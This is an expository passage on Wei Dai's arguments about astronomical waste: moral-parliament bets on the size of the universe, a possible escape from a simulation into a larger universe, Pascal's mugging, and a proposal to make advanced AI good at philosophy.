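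In Dai's example, nobody yet knows whether the universe can support about 10^120 computational operations or incomparably more. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible bets with someone who cares only about themselves. The utilitarian will pay $1 million if the universe turns out to be small, and the selfish person will pay $100,000 if it turns out to be vast. Both are happy with the bet, because the utilitarian thinks money could do far more good in a vast universe.

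The theories' delegates in the imaginary parliament would make the same kind of deal. Our best current guess is that the universe is small in this sense, so delegates for the theories that place the most value on filling it with life would now have to give up their votes. At the 10^17 operations a second that Bostrom allows for a human mind, 10^120 operations would support about 3 × 10^95 years of experience, which on this argument is still too little to have much influence on what we do.

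Nobody actually made this deal, however. Dai wasn't sure people should act as if they had, and admitted still caring about the resources that would be wasted. We also don't yet know how big the universe is, so it may be too early to say who has lost the bet.

Dai (2018), in *Beyond astronomical waste*, considers what a utilitarian who rejects the deal might do instead. Our universe could be a simulation running inside a much larger one, and our descendants might find a way to escape into that universe or influence it, where far more value could be at stake than in our own. If a one in a trillion chance of a billion-year future can outweigh saving lives today, then a one in a trillion chance of reaching a universe 10^100 times as large would seem to outweigh the billion-year future.

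*Beyond Astronomical Waste* also discusses whether this is a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence promises an unimaginably large reward in return for your wallet. Dai isn't sure, but doesn't recommend paying the mugger. Dai instead proposes putting civilisation in a position to work out the right answer, partly by making sure advanced AI is good at philosophy and can correct its users' mistakes. Someone who already puts safety before speed could accept this without changing their plans much, because civilisation has to survive the launch before it can work out anything about other universes.
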